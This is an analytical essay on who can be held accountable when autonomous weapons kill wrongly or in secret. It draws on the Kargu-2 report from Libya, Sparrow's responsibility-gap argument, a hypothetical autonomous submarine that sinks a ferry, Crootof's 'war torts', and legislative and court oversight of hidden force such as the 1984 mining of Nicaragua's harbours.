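Identifying the Kargu-2 in Libya was easier than establishing how it had chosen its targets. The UN experts' report covered fighting in 2020, when the internationally recognised government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by crewless combat aircraft or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

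Many news stories took this to mean that a drone had killed people on its own for the first time. But the panel did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 selected a person without an operator, or state that such an attack had killed anyone. The phrase "remotely engaged" could even suggest that people were controlling some of the weapons. The panel described what the drone's programming allowed, but did not show which mode its users chose.

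The panel's job helps explain the missing evidence. It was monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya, so it needed to show that the drone was in the country and how it got there. Photographs of wreckage could help with that, whichever mode the drone had used.

STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, had advertised the drone's machine-learning software. Its chief executive said later in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had an interest in saying so, but nobody has published evidence that disproves the claim for the attacks in Libya.

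Even radio recordings might not have shown whether a person approved the attack. A signal between the drone and a control station would show only that they were in contact. If there was no signal, the software could have been choosing targets, or an operator could have chosen one before the link went down. Investigators would need the drone's stored video and software settings, or reliable records from the control station.

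On Gaeta's argument, if the government's armed forces launched the drone, its attacks were Libya's acts and Libya is responsible for them, whichever mode the drone was in. The mode would matter much more in a case against the soldier who launched it, because a court would need to know what the soldier had decided and what the software had done afterwards.

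## Which individuals can be held to account?

A state can be responsible for an attack that nobody intended, but a criminal court can convict people only for their own conduct. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that prosecutors must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, as well as showing that the person caused harm. If a silent autonomous submarine misidentifies a ferry as a warship and sinks it, many people will have helped to cause the deaths, but perhaps none of them will have committed a crime.

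In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes a wrong and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether autonomous weapons create such a gap. A person may also deserve moral blame without being guilty of a crime.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made the best-known case that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He holds that people can fight a war justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, an army that ignores this condition treats its enemies like vermin and leaves grieving families not knowing who killed their relatives and why.

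He imagines a crewless aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had a reason, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow considers whom a court could charge instead:

1. **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. If the machine learns from experience, they also cannot predict or control what it does later. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
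2. **The commander.** An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target. The more the machine's own choices determine whom it kills, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
3. **The machine.** Punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people would take seriously, and Sparrow sees no prospect of a machine that could suffer like that.

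Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. An army could insist that the commander answer for everything, but it would then be punishing commanders for acts they did not control. Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

This argument applies to fewer weapons than people often assume. Sparrow wrote about machines with something like their own goals and values, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of his time were comparable to artillery. A submarine that matches engine sounds against a library has no goals of its own, so on his account its commander would be responsible if it sank a ferry, much as a commander is responsible for a stray shell. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later set out to show that autonomous targeting can be ethically justified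 in at least some circumstances.

### Replies to Sparrow

The most direct reply is that people can be to blame for deciding to use the weapon. Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers supports this, because we blame adults who send children into battle, and using children under 15 to fight is itself a war crime. Similarly, a commander does wrong when she releases an unpredictable machine into busy waters, even if she does not control what it does next. But she is to blame only for the risk she took, so if that risk was reasonable, she is not to blame even when the result is terrible.

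Some deaths would then be nobody's fault, as some deaths in war already are. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, and objects only to weapons that typically kill without anyone being responsible. But if a weapon often kills the wrong people, its users can foresee that it will do so again, and they are to blame for continuing to use it. If it rarely does, the deaths resemble other accidents of war. The hardest cases fall in between, when a navy knows that its software will make some serious mistake but doesn't know what kind.

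In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that responsibility can be shared, because the military chain of command already divides it among people at different levels. This works well when each person's share is a real failure, but less well when the faults are small. If a tester was slightly hasty and a commander slightly optimistic, their combined faults could lead the system to sink a ferry without either of them deserving serious punishment.

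A senior person could instead accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, compare this to signing a blank cheque. Victims' families would at least have someone to blame, and a minister who had accepted responsibility might have to resign. But a criminal court could not convict the minister on that basis, because accepting blame in advance is not evidence of intent.

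*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects as incoherent Sparrow's starting point, a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine is not making genuine decisions, the decisions must belong to the people who built and used it. Even if that is right as philosophy, a prosecutor would still have to prove what each of those people knew.

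### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind, which are easiest to see in the case of a commander whose submarine sinks a ferry:

- With direct intent, she wants to sink the ferry.
- With indirect intent, she wants to sink a warship but is practically certain that the submarine will hit the ferry too.
- If she is reckless, she knows there is a serious risk to the ferry and takes it without justification.
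- If she is negligent, she does not notice the risk, but a careful officer would have.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge". A person must either mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars think Article 30 excludes recklessness, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Others argue that the court could convict someone who foresaw that civilians would probably die and accepted it.

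Additional Protocol I uses a different word, "wilfully". In the ICRC's commentary and the case law of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, this includes recklessness. One court might therefore convict a reckless commander whom another would acquit. The Protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land, so a prosecutor in a case about a ship might have to rely on customary or national law.

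The busy patrol in the earlier example, with 2,000 merchant ships and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, had an 86% chance of at least one mistake. A commander who knew this would have taken a very high risk, but would not have been practically certain that a mistake would happen. The chance would reach 99% at about 4,600 ships. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether expecting some mistake during a patrol counts as knowing that a particular attack will hit civilians. Air forces expect some mistakes in any long bombing campaign, and courts do not treat that expectation alone as intent.

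Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is also a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. An officer who sincerely believed that the submarine would attack only warships did not intend to attack a ferry. Failing to check a target properly breaks humanitarian law, but Bo and colleagues point out that it is not a war crime in itself and can serve only as evidence that an attacker meant to hit civilians.

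### Should negligence be a war crime?

Making negligence a war crime would close much of the accountability gap, but Crootof (2016) advises against it in *War Torts*. War is meant to be dangerous, she argues, and if every careless killing were a crime, nearly every commander would be a criminal. Prosecutors would then bring few cases or choose them for political reasons. She also doubts that courts could limit the rule to autonomous weapons, since a careless airstrike can be just as deadly.

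Her warning is reasonable but may overstate the danger. She herself notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for some war crimes committed negligently. American military law also punishes negligent killing as an ordinary offence, and a country could use such a law to prosecute gross carelessness with a weapon without calling it a war crime.

Ordinary criminal law can be stricter than the law of war when the attacker had no right to fight. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, in their absence, of murdering the 298 people aboard Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. The court thought those responsible had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but this did not excuse the defendants, because they had no right to attack any aircraft. Members of a navy fighting in an international war usually have immunity for lawful acts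 of war, so a prosecutor would first have to show that the attack on the ferry was unlawful.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Command responsibility can make a commander liable without proof that she intended a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under her effective control committed crimes, she knew or should have known about them, and she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or refer them for prosecution. The "should have known" test is close to a negligence standard.

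Under current law, the stronger view is that only a human can be a commander's subordinate, so a commander is not liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute if no human under her command committed a crime. Some lawyers would treat an autonomous weapon as a subordinate. But Article 28 makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, and a crime requires a guilty mind, which a machine lacks. The Statute also applies only to natural persons, and a commander cannot punish a submarine or send it for trial.

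Even if courts accepted a machine as a subordinate, they would still have to decide what counts as effective control over it. Bo and colleagues cite one proposal under which a commander has control if she monitors the weapon constantly and can correct it or call it off. The commander of an autonomous submarine that keeps radio silence could do neither. The test would therefore have the perverse effect of letting her escape liability by cutting off contact.

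Prosecutors would also have to prove that the commander had some warning. The Yugoslavia tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Human Rights Watch (2015) asked whether one machine's unlawful attack would put commanders on notice about every machine of the same model. It usually should if the machines run identical software, because a fault in one copy is likely to be in all of them. A commander would therefore be much easier to prosecute for a second such attack than for the first.

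### Who is to blame for the ferry?

Suppose the submarine is six hours into a 12-hour silence. Its orders allow it to attack one class of enemy warship anywhere in its patrol area. The software wrongly matches a ferry's engines to that class, and the submarine fires. Crootof opens her article with a similar case, in which a patrolling weapon sinks a cruise ship, and asks whether anyone is liable.

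The commander who set the patrol area is the most likely defendant. At the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor would probably have to prove that she was practically certain the submarine would attack civilian ships. A court that accepts recklessness would need proof that she knew of a serious risk and took it without justification. Suppose she had a chart showing a ferry route through the area and a test report showing that the software confused ferries with this class of warship. If she had read both, the case for recklessness would be strong. If she had seen only an overall accuracy figure, she might have been at most careless. The evidence would come from the patrol order, her briefing notes and the weapon's manual. Bo and colleagues add that the manual should reflect the conditions set by the weapon's legal review, so ignoring it would be evidence of her state of mind.

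Another officer approved the target class, which determined the engine sounds the submarine would treat as hostile. The prosecutor would have to show that this officer knew the class would include ferries. He might have had an innocent reason for approving a broader class, such as catching warships whose engines sound different after repairs. Investigators would want earlier versions of the target list, the recordings used to make it and any messages in which a colleague objected. If he included ferries on purpose, he would be a human subordinate who had committed a crime, and his commander could be liable under Article 28 for failing to stop him.

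Suppose the tester ran 300 trials without a mistake and reported that the software was safe. Those results are consistent with an error rate of up to about 1 in 100, or 20 mistakes among 2,000 merchant ships. The tester was therefore far too confident, but a statistical error is not in itself a war crime. To convict him of assisting a war crime, the International Criminal Court would need proof that he acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The court would also have to find that a crime took place, and there may have been none if the commander honestly relied on the report. A tester who hid failed trials might still be guilty of fraud or manslaughter under national law. Comparing the report with the raw test data would reveal the deception, if the navy or its contractor had kept the data.

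The developer is further from the attack in time and place. War crimes must be connected to an armed conflict, and she may have written the software years before the war began. The connection is easier to prove if she updated the target-recognition code during the war. Several teams may have worked on the code, and officers may have changed its settings afterwards, so prosecutors would need the company's records of who changed what, which may be in another country. The case would be much simpler if she had secretly programmed the submarine to attack ferries, because a person can commit a crime through others who know nothing about it.

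The minister who authorised the mission probably never saw the target list. Article 28 makes civilian superiors harder to convict than military commanders, because they must have known about their subordinates' crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A minister who effectively acts as a military commander falls under the commanders' "should have known" test. Under either test, a human subordinate must have committed a crime. Evidence of what the minister knew would be in briefing papers and legal advice, which governments usually keep secret.

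Senior officials may nevertheless understand the overall risk best. If the minister approves ten such patrols, the submarines will come within range of 20,000 merchant ships and can be expected to make about 20 mistakes. At least one mistake is virtually certain, although no single commander could be sure of one on her patrol. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has proposed making officials who buy a weapon responsible for failures they would have foreseen if they had reviewed it properly. Crootof objects that this is criminal negligence under another name. Corn's proposal would at least put pressure on the people who can delay a weapon until it is ready, whereas a commander often has to use what she is given.

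### What hiding the weapon adds

People have the same legal duties when a weapon is hard to detect, but violations are harder to prove. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine, U-30, torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* and killed more than 100 people. Its captain said he had mistaken the ship for an armed merchant cruiser. Germany denied responsibility, the navy had the submarine's log altered, and the crew swore to keep the attack secret. The truth came out at the Nuremberg trials, partly through a statement by one of the crew.

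A crewless submarine would have nobody aboard to give such a statement. Survivors of the ferry might have seen only an explosion and be unable to say whether it came from a torpedo, a mine or the engine room. The navy would hold almost all the other evidence, including the submarine itself. Tamper-evident records could make a false log easier to expose, but only if the submarine came back and somebody outside the navy knew to ask for them.

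The silence also makes it easier for a commander to plead ignorance. She can truthfully say that she did not know the ferry was there, that nobody reported the attack and that she had no chance to stop it. Bo and colleagues warn more generally that users of autonomous weapons may be able to use the machine to hide what they intended or knew.

Her ignorance should not last long, however. If the submarine returns with a torpedo missing and a ferry has sunk in its patrol area, she has strong reason to investigate. If she sends it out again with the same software, she can no longer claim that she had no warning. That claim is more convincing if the submarine never returns, because she may then have only a news report about an unexplained sinking.

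### Can choosing silence be a crime?

Cutting communications to keep a military vessel hidden is normally lawful, and crewed submarines have always relied on it. But a commander who does this also chooses not to receive information that might have stopped an attack. She might be to blame for that choice, much as a driver who covers the windscreen is to blame for failing to see a pedestrian.

Whether silence was reckless depends on how much danger it avoided and how much it created. Suppose the submarine will meet ten real enemy warships and that each request for permission to fire carries a 1% risk of revealing it. On the busy patrol, the software should also mistake about two merchant ships for warships, so the submarine would make around 12 requests. The chance that at least one revealed it is

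1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

By avoiding those requests, the commander protects a crewless vehicle from an 11% risk of detection but accepts an 86% chance that it will mistake at least one civilian ship for a warship. That looks reckless. If the patrol area had only 20 merchant ships, the chance of such a mistake would be about 2%, and avoiding the requests would be much easier to defend.

These figures are based on the assumption that an operator would notice the software's mistakes, which may be optimistic if the submarine sends only a brief description. Sending each message might also be riskier near an enemy warship. A court would therefore want to know what the commander could have learned by allowing contact, and whether she considered safer options. For instance, she would need a better reason to stop the submarine from even listening for an abort order than to stop it from transmitting.

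Choosing silence is not in itself an international crime. The choice would matter mainly as evidence of recklessness, or as negligence under national law. Bo and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute whether failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime. Convicting a commander for making herself unable to suspend one would be even harder. The best evidence would be a planning document in which she explained why she wanted silence. Citing enemy sonar would help her defence, but writing that headquarters would rather not know would badly damage it.

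### What SIPRI recommends for investigations

Bo and colleagues think states can keep people responsible if they decide before an attack who must do what. They call for a clear scheme of roles, from developers to commanders, with standards of knowledge and care for each. In the ferry case, such a scheme might require the tester to report which merchant engines the software had misidentified and the commander to confirm that none of those ships used the area. Investigators could then see which step somebody had missed.

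A scheme like this could also make it easier to blame the wrong person. If a junior officer has to sign a form confirming that the area is clear, but has no time or data to check, the navy can point to the signature after a disaster. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Each person's duties would need to match their power to prevent harm.

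Bo and colleagues also want investigators to look beyond war crimes. Several small failures can add up to an unlawful attack without anyone having criminal intent. An administrative inquiry can examine these failures and lead to disciplinary action or new procedures, and a safety investigation can find the technical fault. For the ferry, such inquiries may be more realistic than a trial. But armed forces usually conduct them internally and do not have to publish the details, and critics say they too readily treat civilian deaths as regrettable accidents. Outside investigators generally depend on the state to share evidence willingly, unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council.

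The study's strongest recommendation is against states using a weapon that prevents them from tracing unlawful conduct. It describes digital logs as a promising way to show what a machine did, but says that machine-learning software may not reveal why. A submarine that usually returned with a complete record might meet this standard. One designed to erase its memory or sink after its mission probably would not, unless it left a record elsewhere.

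Crootof has argued that the legality of a weapon has never depended on whether a court could hold an individual responsible for its use. States also lawfully use ordinary mines and torpedoes, which keep no decision records. The recommendation is therefore better understood as a sensible condition for buying or deploying autonomous weapons than as settled law. The study relied on legal research, interviews and an expert workshop, so it does not show how well such investigations would work in practice.

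### Crootof's "war torts"

Crootof would make states pay rather than stretch criminal law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as an injury from a badly maintained machine. She proposes the term "war tort" for a serious violation of humanitarian law that makes a state responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. The same attack could be both a war crime and a war tort.

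Crootof draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when useful machines accidentally injured many people and courts developed tort law in response. Criminal law tries to stop an activity altogether, while tort law makes those who benefit from a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes. Crootof also argues for strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove that the state was careless. The families of the ferry passengers would then not need the commander's briefing notes or the developer's code as evidence. They would also have a claim even if the sinking resulted from many small mistakes.

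Under the 2016 proposal, they would still have to show that the attack was a serious violation of the law. If a court decided that an honest and reasonable mistake was lawful, they might receive nothing. In a later article also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) addresses this by extending the idea to lawful but unintended harm to civilians, whatever weapon caused it.

States already make such payments voluntarily. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. A war torts system would make such payments mandatory, but Crootof acknowledges that governments have shown little interest in creating one. States have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border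 environmental damage, but few have come into force.

A rich state might also treat compensation as a running cost. Taxpayers would pay, while the officials who took the risk might keep their jobs. Larger payments would give governments a stronger reason to be careful, but would make them less likely to join the compensation system.

Strict liability is also harder to enforce when the weapon is hidden. The families don't have to prove what anyone knew, but they must still prove whose submarine sank the ferry. A navy that expected to pay for every mistake would have another reason to deny that its submarine was there.

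## Can legislatures, courts and the public check force they cannot see?

If a navy denies that its submarine sank a ferry, the people best placed to challenge it may be its own citizens. A democracy has several ways to restrain a government that uses force, and each needs something different:

- A legislature needs notice of an operation before it can question it, limit it or cut off its funding.
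- A court needs a claimant who has suffered harm, and evidence of who caused it.
- Journalists need a visible event, or a source who tells them about a hidden one.
- Voters need to feel a cost, such as the deaths of their own soldiers.

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two styles of legislative oversight to police patrols and fire alarms. Legislators can look for problems themselves or wait for someone else to complain, and most prefer to wait because patrols take a lot of work. Concealment is a particular problem for legislators who wait, because few people outside the government know enough to raise the alarm.

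### Three reasons why scrutiny weakens

Arguments about drones and autonomous weapons often mix up three causes of weak scrutiny that affect different checks. Voters feel less of a burden when no crew is at risk. Journalists and courts have little evidence when there is no visible event. When software chooses the target and no human makes a decision at the moment of attack, investigators have to examine earlier decisions about the software, the target list and the launch, but legislators can still receive notice and the press can still report the attack.

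| Example | Crew at risk? | Visible event? | Human decision at the moment of attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret commando raid | Yes | Mostly to people at the scene | Yes |
| Announced strike by a remotely piloted drone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly laid sea mine | Only while laying it | The explosion, but not who laid the mine | No |
| Silent autonomous submarine | No | Perhaps an unexplained sinking | No |

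Autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to escape scrutiny. A government could hide a commando raid in which people made every decision. It could also announce every attack by an autonomous submarine, and its legislature could then debate them.

### What the US government must tell Congress

US law defines a covert action as an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve it in a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must normally report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may at first tell only eight senior members of Congress. The law exempts "traditional military activities", but lawyers dispute where that exemption ends, as Malik, Nayak and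 colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*.

Military operations have their own reporting rules. The defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military operation", a category that mainly covers operations to kill or capture specific people. For offensive cyber operations, including clandestine ones, the Pentagon must brief the committees every quarter and report certain sensitive ones in writing within 48 hours. Malik and colleagues criticise the quarterly briefings because the Pentagon can summarise three months of operations without revealing that officials authorised a particular one.

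The War Powers Resolution of 1973 covers larger uses of force. Congress passed it over President Nixon's veto near the end of the Vietnam War, partly to stop presidents from going to war without its knowledge. A president who sends armed forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report this within 48 hours. The president must then end the hostilities within 60 days, or 90 with an extension, unless Congress approves them. The president must also report when forces "equipped for combat" enter a foreign country.

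A silent, uncrewed submarine might fall outside all of these rules. If the navy sent it on patrol in anticipation of a war, its lawyers could call the patrol a traditional military activity. The 48-hour rule for sensitive military operations might not apply, because the submarine would be hunting a type of ship instead of specific people. The executive branch interprets "equipped for combat" to mean carrying mortars or weapons that take more than one person to operate, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. An uncrewed submarine arguably carries neither. Congress would probably know from the budget that the submarine existed, but might not know where the navy had sent it or what it was allowed to attack.

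### Do attacks without risk count as "hostilities"?

The 60-day limit depends on the word "hostilities", which the War Powers Resolution does not define. In 2011 President Obama continued an air campaign in Libya past the limit. Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, defended this to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Libya and War Powers*. He called "hostilities" an "ambiguous term of art", as Chesney (2011) noted in *An Overview of Harold Koh's Testimony on the WPR*. He argued that the campaign did not qualify because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, there was little risk of escalation, and the military used limited means.

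Low risk to American forces was therefore one of four reasons, although it also supported the claim about escalation, since both relied on the absence of ground troops. In 2025 the argument relied almost entirely on low risk. The US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific in September, accusing them of smuggling drugs, and had killed more than 60 people by early November, when the 60 days ran out. An unnamed senior official said that the law applied only when American personnel were put in harm's way. Drones carried out most of the strikes, and the ships that launched them were too far away for the boats' crews to threaten anyone aboard, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*.

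This reading has some support. The law refers to introducing armed forces into hostilities, which suggests people in danger, and in 1975 the State Department's working definition required an exchange of fire. But Just Security gives several good replies. The House committee that worked on the law wrote that it chose "hostilities" because the word was broader than "armed conflict". Congress was also trying to stop the bombing of Cambodia at the time, so it probably did not mean to exclude air strikes. Later presidents of both parties reported missile strikes as hostilities even when no American was in danger. President Trump did so in 2017 and 2018, and again for the first boat strike.

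The administration also claimed to be in an armed conflict with the smugglers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there were no hostilities. The Obama administration had a similar difficulty over Libya. Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record*, told a senator that American forces were in an armed conflict there for the purposes of international law.

If low risk is enough to avoid the 60-day limit, most attacks by crewless weapons will avoid it, whether or not the weapons are hidden or autonomous. Presidents have also avoided the limit by treating repeated attacks on the same enemy as separate events that each end quickly, according to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group. A president could make the same argument about a submarine that attacked once a month. In May 2026 the White House argued that a ceasefire with Iran had stopped the 60-day clock, a claim that Just Security's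 *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) rejects.

### When Congress can see the strikes

The boat strikes show that a legislature can know about force and still not stop it. The military announces the strikes and posts videos of them. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee jointly asked for the orders and the legal reasoning, and the Pentagon gave them some of the documents, according to Roll Call's *WH* (2025). Congress also limited Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the military handed over unedited video of one attack. The strikes continued, and the reported death toll had reached 249 by the end of November 2026, according to *Trump Admin Kills 6 in Boat Strike* in Truthout, a left-wing news outlet.

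By September 2026 Congress had passed no war powers resolution on the strikes. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026) announced another attempt that month. The main obstacle was political, since the president's party controlled both chambers. Democrats won both in November and will take over in January 2027. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026), Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues that Congress should use the annual defence bill to end the strikes, for example by banning spending on them. Congress could not target such a ban at an operation it did not know about.

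### Courts and unacknowledged attacks

A victim's court case is much harder to prove if the government does not admit the attack. In January 2026, relatives of two Trinidadian men sued the United States over a boat strike that President Trump had announced. They still face legal obstacles, but they do not have to find out whose weapon it was.

Ecuadorian fishermen have sued the United States over an alleged drone strike on their boat, *La Negra Francisca Duarte II*, near the Galápagos Islands on 17 March 2026. The crew say that two small drones carrying explosives hit the boat and that American personnel then detained them. The US government has denied involvement. The crew's lawyer says he has proof that at least one drone was American, according to Rios in *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*. Human Rights Watch examined medical records, photographs, ship-tracking data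 and satellite evidence of a fire but could not identify who had launched the drones, according to IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026).

The fishermen sued in Pittsburgh in November. They have a better chance than most victims of a hidden attack would, because they all survived and can describe the people who held them. But a US court can hear the case only if the government has consented to such claims under the law of the sea. The government will probably also argue that military action is a matter for the president and Congress, according to The Rio Times' *Ecuador Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike* (2026).

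Courts can also force a government to explain itself. The Justice Department's legal opinion on the boat strikes is dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike, and remains classified. Two civil liberties groups sued for its release. In September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the administration's main grounds for secrecy, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*, because officials had repeatedly cited the opinion in public to justify the strikes and the military had adopted it as "working law". He ordered the government to give him the document so that he could decide whether to release it. A judge could not rely on such public statements if officials had never mentioned the operation.

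### British special forces

Britain's Parliament has less access to special forces than the US Congress does. Since 2003 British governments have usually let the House of Commons debate major combat operations in advance, but this is a convention, not a law, and they have not applied it to special forces. Ministers generally refuse to comment on what these troops do. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, oversees the intelligence agencies but not special forces.

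Adding special forces to the committee's remit would not alone let it examine a current mission. Malik and colleagues explain that the committee may consider a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation has ended. The prime minister can therefore block scrutiny of the government's own decisions.

Scrutiny of British special forces has come late and from outside parliament. In 2023 a public inquiry began hearing evidence on whether they had unlawfully killed Afghans, including detainees, between 2010 and 2013. The government had set it up after relatives went to court and the BBC investigated the deaths. Officers had also written emails doubting the official accounts of some raids. All this evidence came from people who had lost relatives, taken part or read the reports.

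### The mining of Nicaragua's harbours

In late 1983 or early 1984, President Reagan authorised the CIA to lay mines in Nicaragua's harbours. The United States was supporting the Contras, rebels who were fighting the country's left-wing Sandinista government, and the CIA wanted to damage the economy by frightening away merchant ships. It paid other Latin Americans, rather than the Contras, to lay the mines from speedboats at the ports of Corinto, Puerto Sandino and El Bluff, and its own officers supervised them.

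The CIA could not hide the mine explosions, so it hid its role in them. Edgar Chamorro, a Contra spokesman, later swore that a CIA officer had woken him at two in the morning and handed him a statement to read on the radio, in which the Contras claimed to have laid the mines. The mines damaged a Dutch dredger and a Soviet tanker, among other vessels. Nicaragua said they killed two people and wounded 14. The United States never issued a public warning to shipping.

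Congress had received limited notice of the mining. The House intelligence committee heard about it at the end of January. William Casey, the CIA's director, mentioned it to the Senate committee in March, in one sentence of a briefing that lasted more than two hours. He said that mines were in the harbours but did not make clear that the CIA had put them there, and most of the senators missed the significance of the remark.

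On 6 April the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the CIA's role. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee and normally an ally of the agency, wrote Casey a furious letter calling the mining an act of war. On 10 April the Senate voted 84 to 12 against spending money on mining Nicaragua's waters, and the House followed two days later by 281 to 111. The votes were not binding, but the administration said the mining had already stopped. Casey apologised and in June agreed to tell the committee about any operation that needed the president's approval. In October Congress banned the CIA and the Pentagon from supporting the Contras.

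Despite the ban, members of the National Security Council's staff secretly kept the Contras supplied, partly with the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. These dealings became public in November 1986. By then Congress had changed its mind and approved $100 million for the Contras. In 1991 it tightened the law on covert action, in part by requiring findings to be in writing.

### The 1986 judgment

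Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to withdraw its consent to cases about Central America. The judges held that the attempt came too late, and in January 1985 the United States stopped taking part.

On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled against the United States. It held by 12 votes to 3 that the mining broke the duties not to use force against another state, intervene in its affairs, violate its sovereignty or interrupt peaceful maritime commerce. It also held, by 14 votes to 1, that failing to warn ships about the mines was unlawful. The Court relied partly on Chamorro's statement and on public statements by American officials, so the earlier exposure of the operation helped Nicaragua prove its case.

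The Court ordered the United States to pay compensation, but the United States never paid, and it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance. A group of Americans living in Nicaragua asked a US court to enforce the judgment, but a federal appeals court dismissed their case in 1988. Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991 after a change of government.

### Did the checks fail or recover?

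The checks failed while the operation was secret. The CIA laid the mines and ships hit them before either chamber voted, and the committees that knew privately did not change that. After exposure, politicians acted within days and a court eventually gave a clear ruling. However, Congress did not stop the wider covert war, and Nicaragua received no compensation. The case is good evidence that exposure can end a particular practice, but weaker evidence that it can hold a government to account.

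The recovery also depended on conditions that a hidden autonomous weapon might remove. The mines exploded in working ports, in plain view. Many people had planned the operation, laid the mines or heard about them, and some talked. If a crewless submarine had laid the mines, no boat crews could have given evidence, although officials in Washington could still have talked to a reporter.

Another problem with learning from this case is that historians can study only the covert operations they know about. If nine out of ten secret operations were never exposed, the known cases would make exposure look far more reliable than it is.

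### What the opinion experiments test

Survey experiments help show whether voters accept force more easily when their own soldiers are safe. Researchers randomly assign people different descriptions of an operation and compare how many in each group support it. Because the assignment is random, any large difference in support probably comes from the descriptions rather than from who read them.

In experiments reported in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support an operation with drones than one with ground troops, but the effect depended on circumstances such as the operation's purpose. An air strike is also usually shorter and cheaper than an invasion, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk to soldiers. Comparing drones with piloted aircraft isolates it better.

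Such a comparison needs many participants. Suppose 500 people read about a drone, 500 others read about a piloted aircraft, and about half of each group approve. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062

or about 6 percentage points. If drones really raised support by 3 points, an experiment of this size would probably miss it. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 3 points.

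Michael Horowitz tested attitudes to autonomous weapons in two survey experiments published in 2016. Americans were much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. Simple polls can miss these effects. In a 2020–21 Ipsos poll for campaigners, about 61% of nearly 19,000 people across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons, but respondents were not asked to weigh that objection against soldiers' lives.

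All of these experiments told people about the operation, so they measure reactions to lower risk, not to concealment. Voters cannot judge an attack they never hear about. Rachel Myrick came closer to testing secrecy in *Why So Secretive?* (2020), which asked Americans to judge operations that a president had kept secret. Respondents cared more about whether an operation succeeded than about its secrecy. If that holds outside surveys, voters who learn of a hidden attack may forgive it if it works and punish it if it goes wrong, for example by sinking a ferry.

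### The double black box

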